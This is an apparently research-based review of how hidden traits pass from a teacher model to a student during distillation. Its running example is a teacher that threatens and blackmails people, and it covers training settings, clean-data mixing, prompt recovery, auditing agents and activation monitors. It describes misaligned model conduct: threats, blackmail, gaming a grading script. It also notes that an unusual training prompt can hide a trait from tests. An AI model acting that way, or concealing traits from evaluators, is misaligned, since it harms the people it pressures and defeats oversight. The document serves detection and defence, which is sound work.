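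Another option is to reword the prompts. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that either this or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer of hidden preferences. Both measures take little effort, but they may do less for T's answers, because some of the trait could be visible in the prose and would remain visible if the question were reworded.

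### The price of replacement

Training on replacement answers can make a student less capable. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* describes students trained on another model's answers to prompts unrelated to the later tests. They mostly kept their scores on instruction following and general knowledge, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. The damage varied a good deal with the choice of teacher and student. This is a reason to replace a small, well-chosen part of the data before replacing all of it, and to repeat the ordinary ability tests afterwards.

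Instead of changing teachers, the team could have T answer each flagged prompt again until the judge accepts the result. Conmy lists this among the ideas still to test. But every accepted answer would still come from T and be chosen by the same filter that may have missed the trait before.

### Counting T's answers

In the running example, the team's keyword list matches 90 of T's 20,000 answers. Of these, 20 contain real threats and 70 are harmless, because programmers write about "threat models" and "exposed ports". A judge model flags another 180 answers in which T pressures someone by hinting at private information. The team rejects these 180 and the 20 real threats, and keeps the 70 harmless answers.

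It then looks for prompts that resemble the situations in which S makes threats, whether or not T's answers to them look suspicious. It finds 1,000 more, about disputes, complaints and negotiations. A second teacher, U, which made no threats when the team tested it, answers these and the 200 rejected prompts. The team can now compare several versions of the dataset:

| Version | T's answers | U's answers | Total |
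|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 200 rejected answers dropped | 19,800 | 0 | 19,800 |
| Rejected answers and 1,000 dispute prompts dropped | 18,800 | 0 | 18,800 |
| Rejected answers and 1,000 dispute answers replaced | 18,800 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| Rejected answers and 1,000 random answers replaced | 18,800 | 1,200 | 20,000 |

For the random version, U answers another 1,000 prompts chosen without regard to subject. Each version needs its own training run, and preferably several, because the agent study's results varied widely between seeds.

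The Gemini and Nemotron results suggest that dropping the dispute prompts will help little more than dropping the 200 rejected answers, and that replacing the dispute answers has the best chance of reducing the threats. If the random version works equally well, the subject of the prompts hardly mattered, and the team can replace whichever answers U writes best. If both fail, the team may have guessed the wrong subject, and it can try other groups of prompts, such as role-play, or have U answer all 20,000.

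## Training settings that strengthen or weaken transfer

The team now has to decide how to train S on its dataset of 18,800 answers from T and 1,200 from U. In one experiment, two students trained on the same number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats differed only in their training settings. One named cats in 3% of its answers and the other in 87%.

### LoRA rank and the quantity of data

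Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Transfer first grew and then shrank as the rank rose. Students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 9.1% of their answers at rank 4, about the same as the original model's 8.9%. The rate reached 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning did not transfer any preference. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which would make it easy to avoid.

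Lawrence Feng, of Carnegie Mellon University, disputed the inverted U in *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right…* (2026). Nief and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every rank, but the best learning rate depends on the rank. A LoRA of rank r is the sum of r simple pieces. Nief and colleagues kept the scaling factor α/r at 1, so a step of a given size changed the model less, roughly speaking, at rank 1 than at rank 256, and the low-rank students barely changed. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank and discarded students that wrote incoherent text, the inverted U disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly.

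The weak transfer at high ranks depended on the amount of data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng and four colleagues compared three dataset sizes. With 10,000 lists, students with ranks of 32 and above barely acquired the cat preference. With 25,800, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000, transfer was strong at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Even after 40 passes through the 10,000 lists, the higher-rank students showed less transfer than after two passes through the 25,800.

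Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a small dataset by memorising it, but that this takes many adjustable weights and gets harder with every new list. A general change, such as a liking for cats, makes the student more likely to produce all the lists. A low rank or a large dataset would therefore favour the general change. They tested this by adding a penalty on large weights to a rank-256 student trained on 10,000 lists. Its preference for cats rose to about the level of a rank-8 student trained without the penalty. Developers commonly use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much, but here the penalty strengthened an unwanted change.

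Changing the training algorithm does not reliably prevent transfer either. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed an adaptive algorithm such as Adam, but Feng and colleagues later got transfer at rank 8 with plain gradient descent when they trained on 100,000 different lists. They did not get it when they repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps.

Transfer also occurs in other models when training is not low-rank. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL students trained on 100,000 number lists. Their average gain in the log-probability of answers showing the trait fell only slightly, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, students in the cat experiment still generated cats more often than the original model did.

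Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, although full fine-tuning passes on little from a few tens of thousands of number lists. Feng and colleagues also saw weaker transfer with full fine-tuning when Gemma students learned from filtered prose written by teachers biased in favor of the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan.

The team should not rely on this for S, because its 20,000 answers are far longer than lists of ten numbers and the counts are not comparable. The effect of rank also varies. In Feng's first tests with preference data chosen by Logit-Linear Selection, transfer rose with rank, but in the later paper it stayed flat or fell. Feng and colleagues suspect that more complex traits need higher ranks, and a readiness to threaten people may be more complex than a favourite animal. However, they reported each rank at the learning rate that produced the strongest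 trait, so a team that picks its learning rate for good answers may see less transfer than they reported.

### The system prompt used in training

Nief and colleagues' other main finding, about system prompts, has held up better. Qwen's standard system prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." They trained students with this prompt, with a version that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and with an empty prompt, then tested each student under all three. The table shows how often the rank-32 students of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves.

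| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the student whose training prompt matched the test prompt had the highest rate. The two mismatched students had similar rates, so those rates probably reflect the test prompt more than anything the students learned from the numbers. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in almost every answer when tested under that prompt, but less often than the original model when tested under Qwen's. Testing it only under Qwen's prompt would therefore miss the preference.

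Some prompts produced little transfer even when training and testing used the same one. With "You are helpful." the preference for wolves never rose above about 13% at any rank, and a paragraph of nonsense produced no more transfer. The student seems to attach the preference to an assistant's name when the prompt includes one. Treating a plain prompt as a safeguard would still be risky, because this evidence comes from preferences hidden in number lists. When the trait was visible in the text, as in Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments, training under "You are a helpful assistant" let it spread to other prompts.

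### Learning from text or from probabilities

The team could also train S on T's probabilities, known as soft labels, which contain more information about T than its text does. Suppose that at some point in a reply to a late supplier, T gives the word "leverage" a probability of 3%, where a teacher without the trait would give it 1%. In sampled text, the word appears in about three of every hundred such places instead of one, and it takes a couple of hundred places to tell the two teachers apart. Soft labels include the 3% every time, even where T wrote something harmless.

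On-policy distillation helps transfer the trait in a different way. T scores text that S writes, so training directly adjusts the outputs S tends to produce, and T continues to score new text as S changes.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared these methods on harmful behaviour. They made each teacher by training an ordinary chat model on 4,100 harmful examples of a single kind, such as bad medical advice or misleading sports summaries. The students started from the same chat model and used 240 harmless prompts on many topics. When the teacher wrote the answers, another model removed any that seemed even mildly misaligned. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over teachers and tests.

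| Model | Teacher | SFT on the teacher's text | Soft labels on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The on-policy students received only the teacher's probability for each token they had written, not its probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They still became more misaligned than the SFT students and about as misaligned as students trained on full soft labels. Tang and colleagues also found that soft labels transferred preferences more consistently than number lists. In their tests, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 distinct texts.

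Askin and colleagues filtered misaligned answers out of the students' own writing before each update, which discarded 15–20% of the text, but the students ended up just as misaligned. The teacher's scores on harmless answers were therefore enough to change the students, even without rewards for the bad answers they occasionally wrote.

With soft labels, one model can write the text and another can supply the probabilities, so researchers can measure the influence of each. Askin and colleagues used two Qwen3-14B teachers, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. The teacher that supplied the probabilities affected the student's misalignment far more than the teacher that wrote the text. On four tests, students trained on the medical teacher's probabilities averaged 52.8% misaligned answers when that teacher had written the text and 51.7% when the sports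 teacher had. Students trained on the sports teacher's probabilities averaged 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical teacher's.

The team had U rewrite 1,200 answers in its dataset, but this would probably do little good if T then supplied the probabilities for those answers.

The prompts affect how much of the trait passes to the student. Askin and colleagues gave Llama students more than six times as many examples, but all of them were mathematics problems. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 57.6% to 25.6% with SFT and from 67.2% to 24.5% with on-policy distillation, but remained above the original model's 6.7%. The rate was 21.8% even when the teacher only supplied probabilities for the reference solutions that came with the problems.

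The same methods can also reverse misalignment. Misaligned students trained on general prompts with a well-behaved teacher returned almost to the original model's level, whether they learned from text or from scores. The team could therefore follow its training on T's answers with a short round of distillation from a clean relative of B. However, Askin and colleagues' students had learned their misalignment from only a few thousand examples, after extensive safety training, and more deeply trained traits may be harder to remove. The trait may also persist under some prompts even if it no longer appears in ordinary tests.

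### Mixing in clean data

Adding clean examples can weaken or strengthen a hidden preference. Clarke and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated transfer by having an unbiased teacher write 25% of the data. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, clean data strengthened the trait because something in the prompt distinguished the clean examples from the biased ones.

Clarke and colleagues' clearest example for safety involves inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, such as gaming a grading script. In inoculation prompting, they add a system prompt that asks for that behaviour, so that the model will connect the behaviour with the request and behave normally without it. Clarke and colleagues included such a prompt in their examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B students,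 each trained on 970 examples, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given that prompt or a normal one.

| Model | With the inoculation prompt | With a normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on inoculated examples only | 6.7% | Close to the original model |
| Student trained on 20% inoculated and 80% clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Every training set was the same size, so extra training cannot explain the rise. A similar system prompt that did not describe gaming the grader also raised the mixed student's rate, to 9.5% from the original model's 5.0%. These figures are each run's highest rate during training, so they may overstate a finished model's rate.

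Clarke and colleagues turn their explanation of the bird-name results into a small regression model. The student attributes the trait either to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to a cue that marks the examples, such as a name or a system prompt. In ordinary conversation the cue may appear without the task, and the model predicts that the student will then show this fraction of the teacher's trait:

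L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of marked examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task as the marked ones and 0 if the tasks are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively, during training. Because the task makes up most of each example, a small adjustment is enough to link the trait to it, so a is much smaller than c.

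With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 marked examples and no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%, so the student attributes nearly everything to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks the last term to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. If the 100,000 added examples are unrelated to the task, L stays at 3%.

The similarity of the clean data also mattered in the experiments. When the researchers replaced the clean examples with standard collections of instructions, code or mathematics, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 15.7% to between 6.0% and 9.7%. In the experiment with number lists and German, removing the names from all the examples reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried. Among other things, the regression model does not explain why a large enough set of marked examples can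 sometimes pass on a trait without any clean data.

The team's own dataset is such a mixture, and the cue could be a system prompt that only T's answers carry, a distinctive heading or a separate set of prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this as a defence. The team can easily give every example the same system prompt and layout, but the subjects will still differ because it deliberately gave U the disputes and complaints.

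### Holding back a known trait

Liu and colleagues tried to stop a trait from growing during training by monitoring the student's drift in the trait direction and penalising it.

They begin with a fixed set of questions, each with several candidate answers, some of which show the trait. From the original model's reaction to the trait prompt, they work out how to combine the log-probabilities of these answers into a single trait score. During training, they recalculate the student's score every five steps. If it has moved by δ from its starting value, and the permitted range runs from −h to h, the training loss is

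loss = ordinary loss + λ × (distance of δ outside the range)²

The penalty applies only when the student moves outside the range, and λ sets how strongly it pushes the student back. The table shows the effect on students trained on number lists. The last column gives the change in how accurately they predicted the teacher's numbers.

| Model and trait | Original model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with the penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
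|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.08 |
| Qwen, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.10 |
| Qwen, tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% | −0.14 |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.00 |
| Llama, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.34 |

The penalty removed most of the transfer. It had almost no effect on how well Qwen predicted the teacher's numbers, but worsened Llama's predictions by about four points. Tigers fell well below their starting rate, so the penalty did not just restore the original behaviour. Predicting a teacher's numbers is a poor substitute for useful work, so these results do not show how the penalty would affect the quality of S's emails or code.

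Liu and colleagues also tried a general penalty that keeps all the student's probabilities close to the original model's. Reducing malicious answers as much with this penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Together with Feng and colleagues' results, this suggests that a general penalty is a poor way to block the trait. A mild penalty can favour the trait, and one strong enough to block it may also block much of what the student should learn.

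The main weakness of the targeted penalty is that the team must know the trait in advance. It could write questions about threats because it has seen T make them, but the penalty would not stop S from inheriting a habit that nobody had noticed. A steady score also does not guarantee steady behaviour, because a student may change in ways the chosen questions do not measure. Liu and colleagues list longer training as an open risk for this reason, and cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after researchers had blocked one internal route to it. If the team uses the penalty, it should judge S on scenarios it did not use to calculate the score.

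### Settings for S

Training on text is a better default than training on T's probabilities. The team loses some of the efficiency of soft labels and on-policy distillation, but it can inspect, filter and replace the data. If it needs those methods, it should focus on finding a clean teacher to do the scoring, since changing the text offers little protection.

It also makes sense to use no more of T's answers than S needs to learn the job, because more unique data strengthened hidden preferences at every rank. The team can choose the rank and learning rate that give the best answers from S, then run the threat test on a model trained with the same settings. A small trial with different settings can be misleading. For example, full fine-tuning on a small sample might produce no threats even if training on the complete dataset would. A low-rank trial would probably be more sensitive, at least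 to simple traits.

Every example should have the same format and the same system prompt, the one S will normally use. This makes the trait more likely to appear when the team looks for it, but does not remove it. The targeted penalty is a reasonable addition for threats, which the team already knows about.

By contrast, training S under an unusual prompt and leaving that prompt out afterwards mainly hides the trait. S might pass every test under its normal prompt and still make threats under another. If customers can write their own system prompts, a team can't ensure that none of them resembles the training prompt. Inoculation prompting carries the same risk, though it may be useful when the team can't avoid training on bad examples.

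## Testing the dataset and the trained model

Before paying for the full training run, the team can search the dataset for a hidden trait and train a few small trial students. After the run, it can question S and compare S's internal workings with B's.

### Searching for the prompt behind a dataset

Hu and colleagues recovered favourite animals from number lists with a search called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). It needs only the dataset and the base model, and it looks for a readable system prompt that makes the model most likely to write the answers in the dataset.

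SALVE relies on their proof that no prompt predicts the answers better than the one that produced them, s*. Under any other prompt s, the model's average loss is higher by

D(model with s* ‖ model with s)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hu and colleagues also show that no other prompt ties with s*, provided that the model's weights began as continuous random numbers and went through finitely many training steps.

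The proof assumes unlimited answers, sampled at temperature 1 from the model's full distribution, with no filtering. The experiments broke all of these assumptions, because they used 10,000 filtered answers and settings that exclude unlikely tokens. T's answers would break them too. The proof also gives no way of finding the best prompt among all possible texts, so SALVE approximates it in three steps:

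1. Train a soft prompt. The program puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the frozen model predicts the dataset well. The vectors need not correspond to any words.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words. It often gives a generic reply such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. Build a better wording one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 continuations for each of four partial prompts. The program measures the loss of all 64 on a sample of the data and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the best prompt it has seen.

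SALVE succeeded in 18 of 20 runs on Qwen data, with five runs on each of four datasets whose teachers loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One prompt for the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that do not put a soft prompt into words never named the animal in 20 runs each, though some found gibberish strings that predicted the numbers nearly as well. LARGO, an older method that does put soft prompts into words, succeeded in 17 runs, so SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search added little here. A SALVE run took about 1.5 hours on one A100 processor.

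SALVE can also find a trait in data that does not pass it on under standard training, so a positive result does not mean that S will acquire the trait. It is still a useful warning, because other training settings might transfer the trait. When the researchers diluted the Qwen datasets with neutral numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the dilution at which students began to prefer it.

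T is a harder case because it acquired its threats through fine-tuning, so there is no trait prompt to recover. Hu and colleagues did not test teachers fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Their closest test used teachers steered by a trained vector, and only 22 of 108 runs produced a prompt naming the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but a different one fitted the data better. They also tested only datasets they had built to contain a hidden trait. A single prompt may capture only the strongest features of a dataset, and in T's case these might be politeness and tidy code.

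Recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One recovered from data selected for sycophancy included remarks about carbs. The team should therefore run SALVE on answers from a teacher without the trait for comparison. If only T's data yields a prompt about pressure or leverage, that is worth following up, but a bland prompt is not evidence that the data is safe.

### A trial run with a matched control

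A trial run tests more directly whether the trait passes to the student. The team trains one copy of B on a large sample of T's answers, and a second copy, the control, on the same prompts with answers from a teacher that makes no threats. Both runs should use the same settings, data order and random seed. If T began making threats during reinforcement learning, its checkpoint from just before that stage is a good control teacher. U is a poorer choice because it differs from T in many other ways.

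Comparing the trial student only with B would be misleading, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever traits its teacher has. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this using judges that each had a favourite animal and scored students' lists of numbers or invented words. It compared pairs of students that started from the same weights and saw the same prompts but had judges with different favourites. The change common to both students varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal from the judge's preference. In most settings, both students changed in the same direction and differed only in how much.

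### How many answers and how many runs

The team then has to decide how many test answers to collect from each group. A standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the control's rate of threats and p₂ is the rate the team wants to be able to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 5% to 10%,

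n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Detecting a rise from 5% to 26%, about as large as the rise in blackmail in Conmy's Nemotron student, takes only about 43 answers per group. Detecting the difference between 4% and 12%, the rates in the running example, takes about 180 per group, so the 100 test runs per model were too few to detect it reliably.

The formula treats every answer as independent evidence about T's data, but answers from one training run are not independent because they all come from the same weights. If chance in that run produced a student unusually prone to threats, all its answers will reflect this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tested three identically trained students of a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they hated, one student named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two did so in less than 1%. Thousands more answers from any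 one student would not have revealed this variation.

With k training runs and m answers from each, the variance of the average rate is

v/k + p(1 − p)/(k × m)

where v is the variance between runs and p is the average rate. Suppose that p is 10% and that the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 430 answers from one run, the standard error is 5.2 points, and more answers can never bring it below 5. With 86 answers from each of five runs, the total is the same but the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

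The team should calculate one rate for each run and compare the runs. If the teacher makes no difference, all three students will score above all three controls by chance one time in 20. With five students and five controls, this will happen one time in 252. The test scenarios should vary too, since 86 answers to one blackmail story mostly measure the student's reaction to that story.

If the students make more threats than the controls, the team can replace T's answers to chosen groups of prompts to find out which groups contribute to the increase.

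### Which traits to test

The obvious traits to test are those on which T differs from B, but a student may acquire a related trait instead. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with different favourite colours, animals or cities. There were 30 possible favourites in each category. For every teacher, they measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30:

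gain(z, z′) = average of log [P_after(z′) / P_before(z′)]

Here z is the teacher's favourite, z′ is a possible answer, and the average covers ten questions. If the teacher's favourite colour is emerald and the student becomes twice as likely to answer "green", the gain for green is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The gains clustered among related answers, so a student whose teacher preferred emerald could gain more for green than for emerald. In all 30 combinations of model, category, data type and training method, a teacher's preference spread more to related answers than to unrelated ones. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), and in 508 cases an answer from the same group did. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what the data changed. The gains covered broad groups of related answers early in training and became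 more specific later, so a short trial may show a related trait more clearly than the teacher's own.

The test should also cover the opposite of the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students of the cat-hating teacher had picked up its focus on cats but not its dislike of them. This did not happen in every case, since students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely called it their favourite colour.

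Nobody has shown that threats form a similar cluster, but the team has good reason to test S for bribery, deception, leaking private information and sabotage as well as blackmail. It should also check whether S has become unusually submissive towards managers.

The team should run each test under several system prompts, because Nief and colleagues found that a preference can disappear when the test prompt differs from the training prompt. The form of the question also matters. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed animal preferences to students through written reasoning about mathematics and common-sense questions. The students seldom showed the preference when asked for their favourite animal in the usual way, but showed it more often when the question also asked them to reason step by step. S will learn from office emails and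 code, so some of its tests should be office emails and coding tasks.

### Questioning the finished student

After training S, the team can repeat the same tests, but these cover only traits that somebody thought of. To look for other traits, the team can use an auditing agent, a language model that holds many conversations with S and reports anything suspicious.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents detect a model's hidden preferences. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and chose checkpoints that showed the preference only when asked about animals or drinks. An agent called Petri, which was told to look for preferences but not which ones, identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. Another agent identified them in 13% and 17%.

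Running more sessions and acting on any positive report is risky because it also makes a false report more likely. If the sessions were independent, ten of them would identify the owl preference at least once 99% of the time. But if an agent wrongly reported some preference in 10% of its sessions with a clean model, ten sessions would produce at least one false report 65% of the time. Talaei and colleagues therefore compare the share of sessions that succeed and warn against relying on the best one.

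They improved detection by exaggerating the preference. They attached a small trainable prefix to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The prefix is too small to copy every change, so it mostly captures the strongest consistent one, and the preference then appears in unrelated conversations. Petri's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. On Qwen3-4B, the rates rose from 12% to 40% and from 8% to 47%, respectively. Imitating the suspect model with LoRA or full fine-tuning worked much less well, apparently because these methods could also copy the model's tendency to hide the preference.

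The team could use this method, which requires B and the token probabilities of both models. However, Talaei and colleagues tested only simple preferences that came from a prompted teacher, and the prefix works much like a prompt. The method may be less effective with a trait like T's.

### Comparing activations before and after training

A model's activations can change before its answers do, so the team can run the same neutral prompts through B and S and compare the activations without having to provoke a threat.

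In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) first found directions in the original model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured the average movement along these directions on 115 prompts. They used a statistical model, calibrated on earlier training runs, to convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor gave a warning by the time the measured rate passed 6%.

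*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for smaller amounts of harmful data. It breaks the change in activations into separate features and discards those that mainly reflect style and formatting. It detected harmful medical advice that made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, whereas a method that looked for harm in the model's exaggerated outputs found nothing below 7.5%. Harmless changes of persona did not trigger CANARY. The main test used a model with only 0.5 billion weights.

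In both studies, the harmful training data was openly harmful. Nghiem and colleagues included number lists with sinister associations, but these did not make their models misaligned, so the monitor's results provide little evidence about hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* provides a more relevant test, on students trained only on ordinary number lists. Its "weight lens" compares a student's LoRA update with the directions that represent different words in the original model, and picks the word that the update promotes most.

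| Method | Training data | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues, activations | Risky financial advice and misinformation | 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints | 2.0% of safe checkpoints |
| Parekh, activations | 1% harmful medical advice | 100% of contaminated models | Below 2.5%, set by the threshold |
| Weight lens, LoRA weights | Number lists from teachers with a favourite animal or colour | 90% of students with a trait | None of 10 neutral students |

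The last false-alarm figure is the least certain. A method that wrongly flags 26% of neutral students would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

The same work compared three ways of identifying a student's trait from 30 options. The weight lens ranked the correct trait first for 25 of 30 students. The change in activations did so for 23, or 27 when the researchers used other students for comparison. The probabilities of the students' own answers did so for at most 17, and for only five when the original model was the sole comparison. Reading a student's internals therefore identified its trait more often than asking it questions, at least for traits that a word or short phrase can name.

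Other methods give a rougher indication. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. For a student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher, the method produced words such as "kitten", "pet" and "furry". *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) isolated a feature that had changed in a similar student. Strengthening that feature in the original model made it mention dogs and dolphins more often, as well as cats, so an auditor would know to ask about animals but not which one.

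A readiness to threaten people has no single name that the weight lens could detect. To test S for it, the team could adapt the approach of Blank and colleagues by averaging the difference between T's activations and B's, then checking whether S's activations have shifted in the same direction. The control students are essential for this test too, because in Blank and colleagues' experiments, students of an unprompted teacher still had a similarity of about 0.1 to the trait direction.

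An alarm from any of these methods is a reason to test S's behaviour more thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that S is dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also change activations substantially, and that their monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method. If nobody has calibrated a monitor on traits like T's, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that S is safe.

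### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, looks for an unknown trait by comparing several datasets from one teacher. They would divide T's answers by task, such as emails, code and summaries, and train a separate copy of B on each set. The skills differ between sets, so they should change the weights by different amounts, while a trait that T brings to every task should change them by about the same amount each time.

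The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance. Suppose that three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in another. The average movement is larger in the second direction, but its ratio of mean to variance is only about 0.6, compared with 150 in the first. The full calculation does this for all directions at once:

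u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change, and the matrix S (not the student) records how the changes vary between datasets. Egan and colleagues prove that u lies close to the trait direction if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and the trait's strength does not vary with the skills.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten kinds of data, including numbers, code, lists of names and news summaries. Removing the direction from a student suppressed its animal preference with little effect on its task performance. Strengthening the direction made the student mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait without a test designed for it.

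All the students used rank-8 LoRA, and all the traits were animal preferences from a system prompt that stayed the same across tasks. T's threats may be less consistent, appearing in emails about disputes without affecting sorting functions. The calculation also returns a direction even when there is no harmful trait. For T, that direction might be a polite tone the team wants to keep, so someone has to read the exaggerated model's answers and write an ordinary test for any trait they seem to show.
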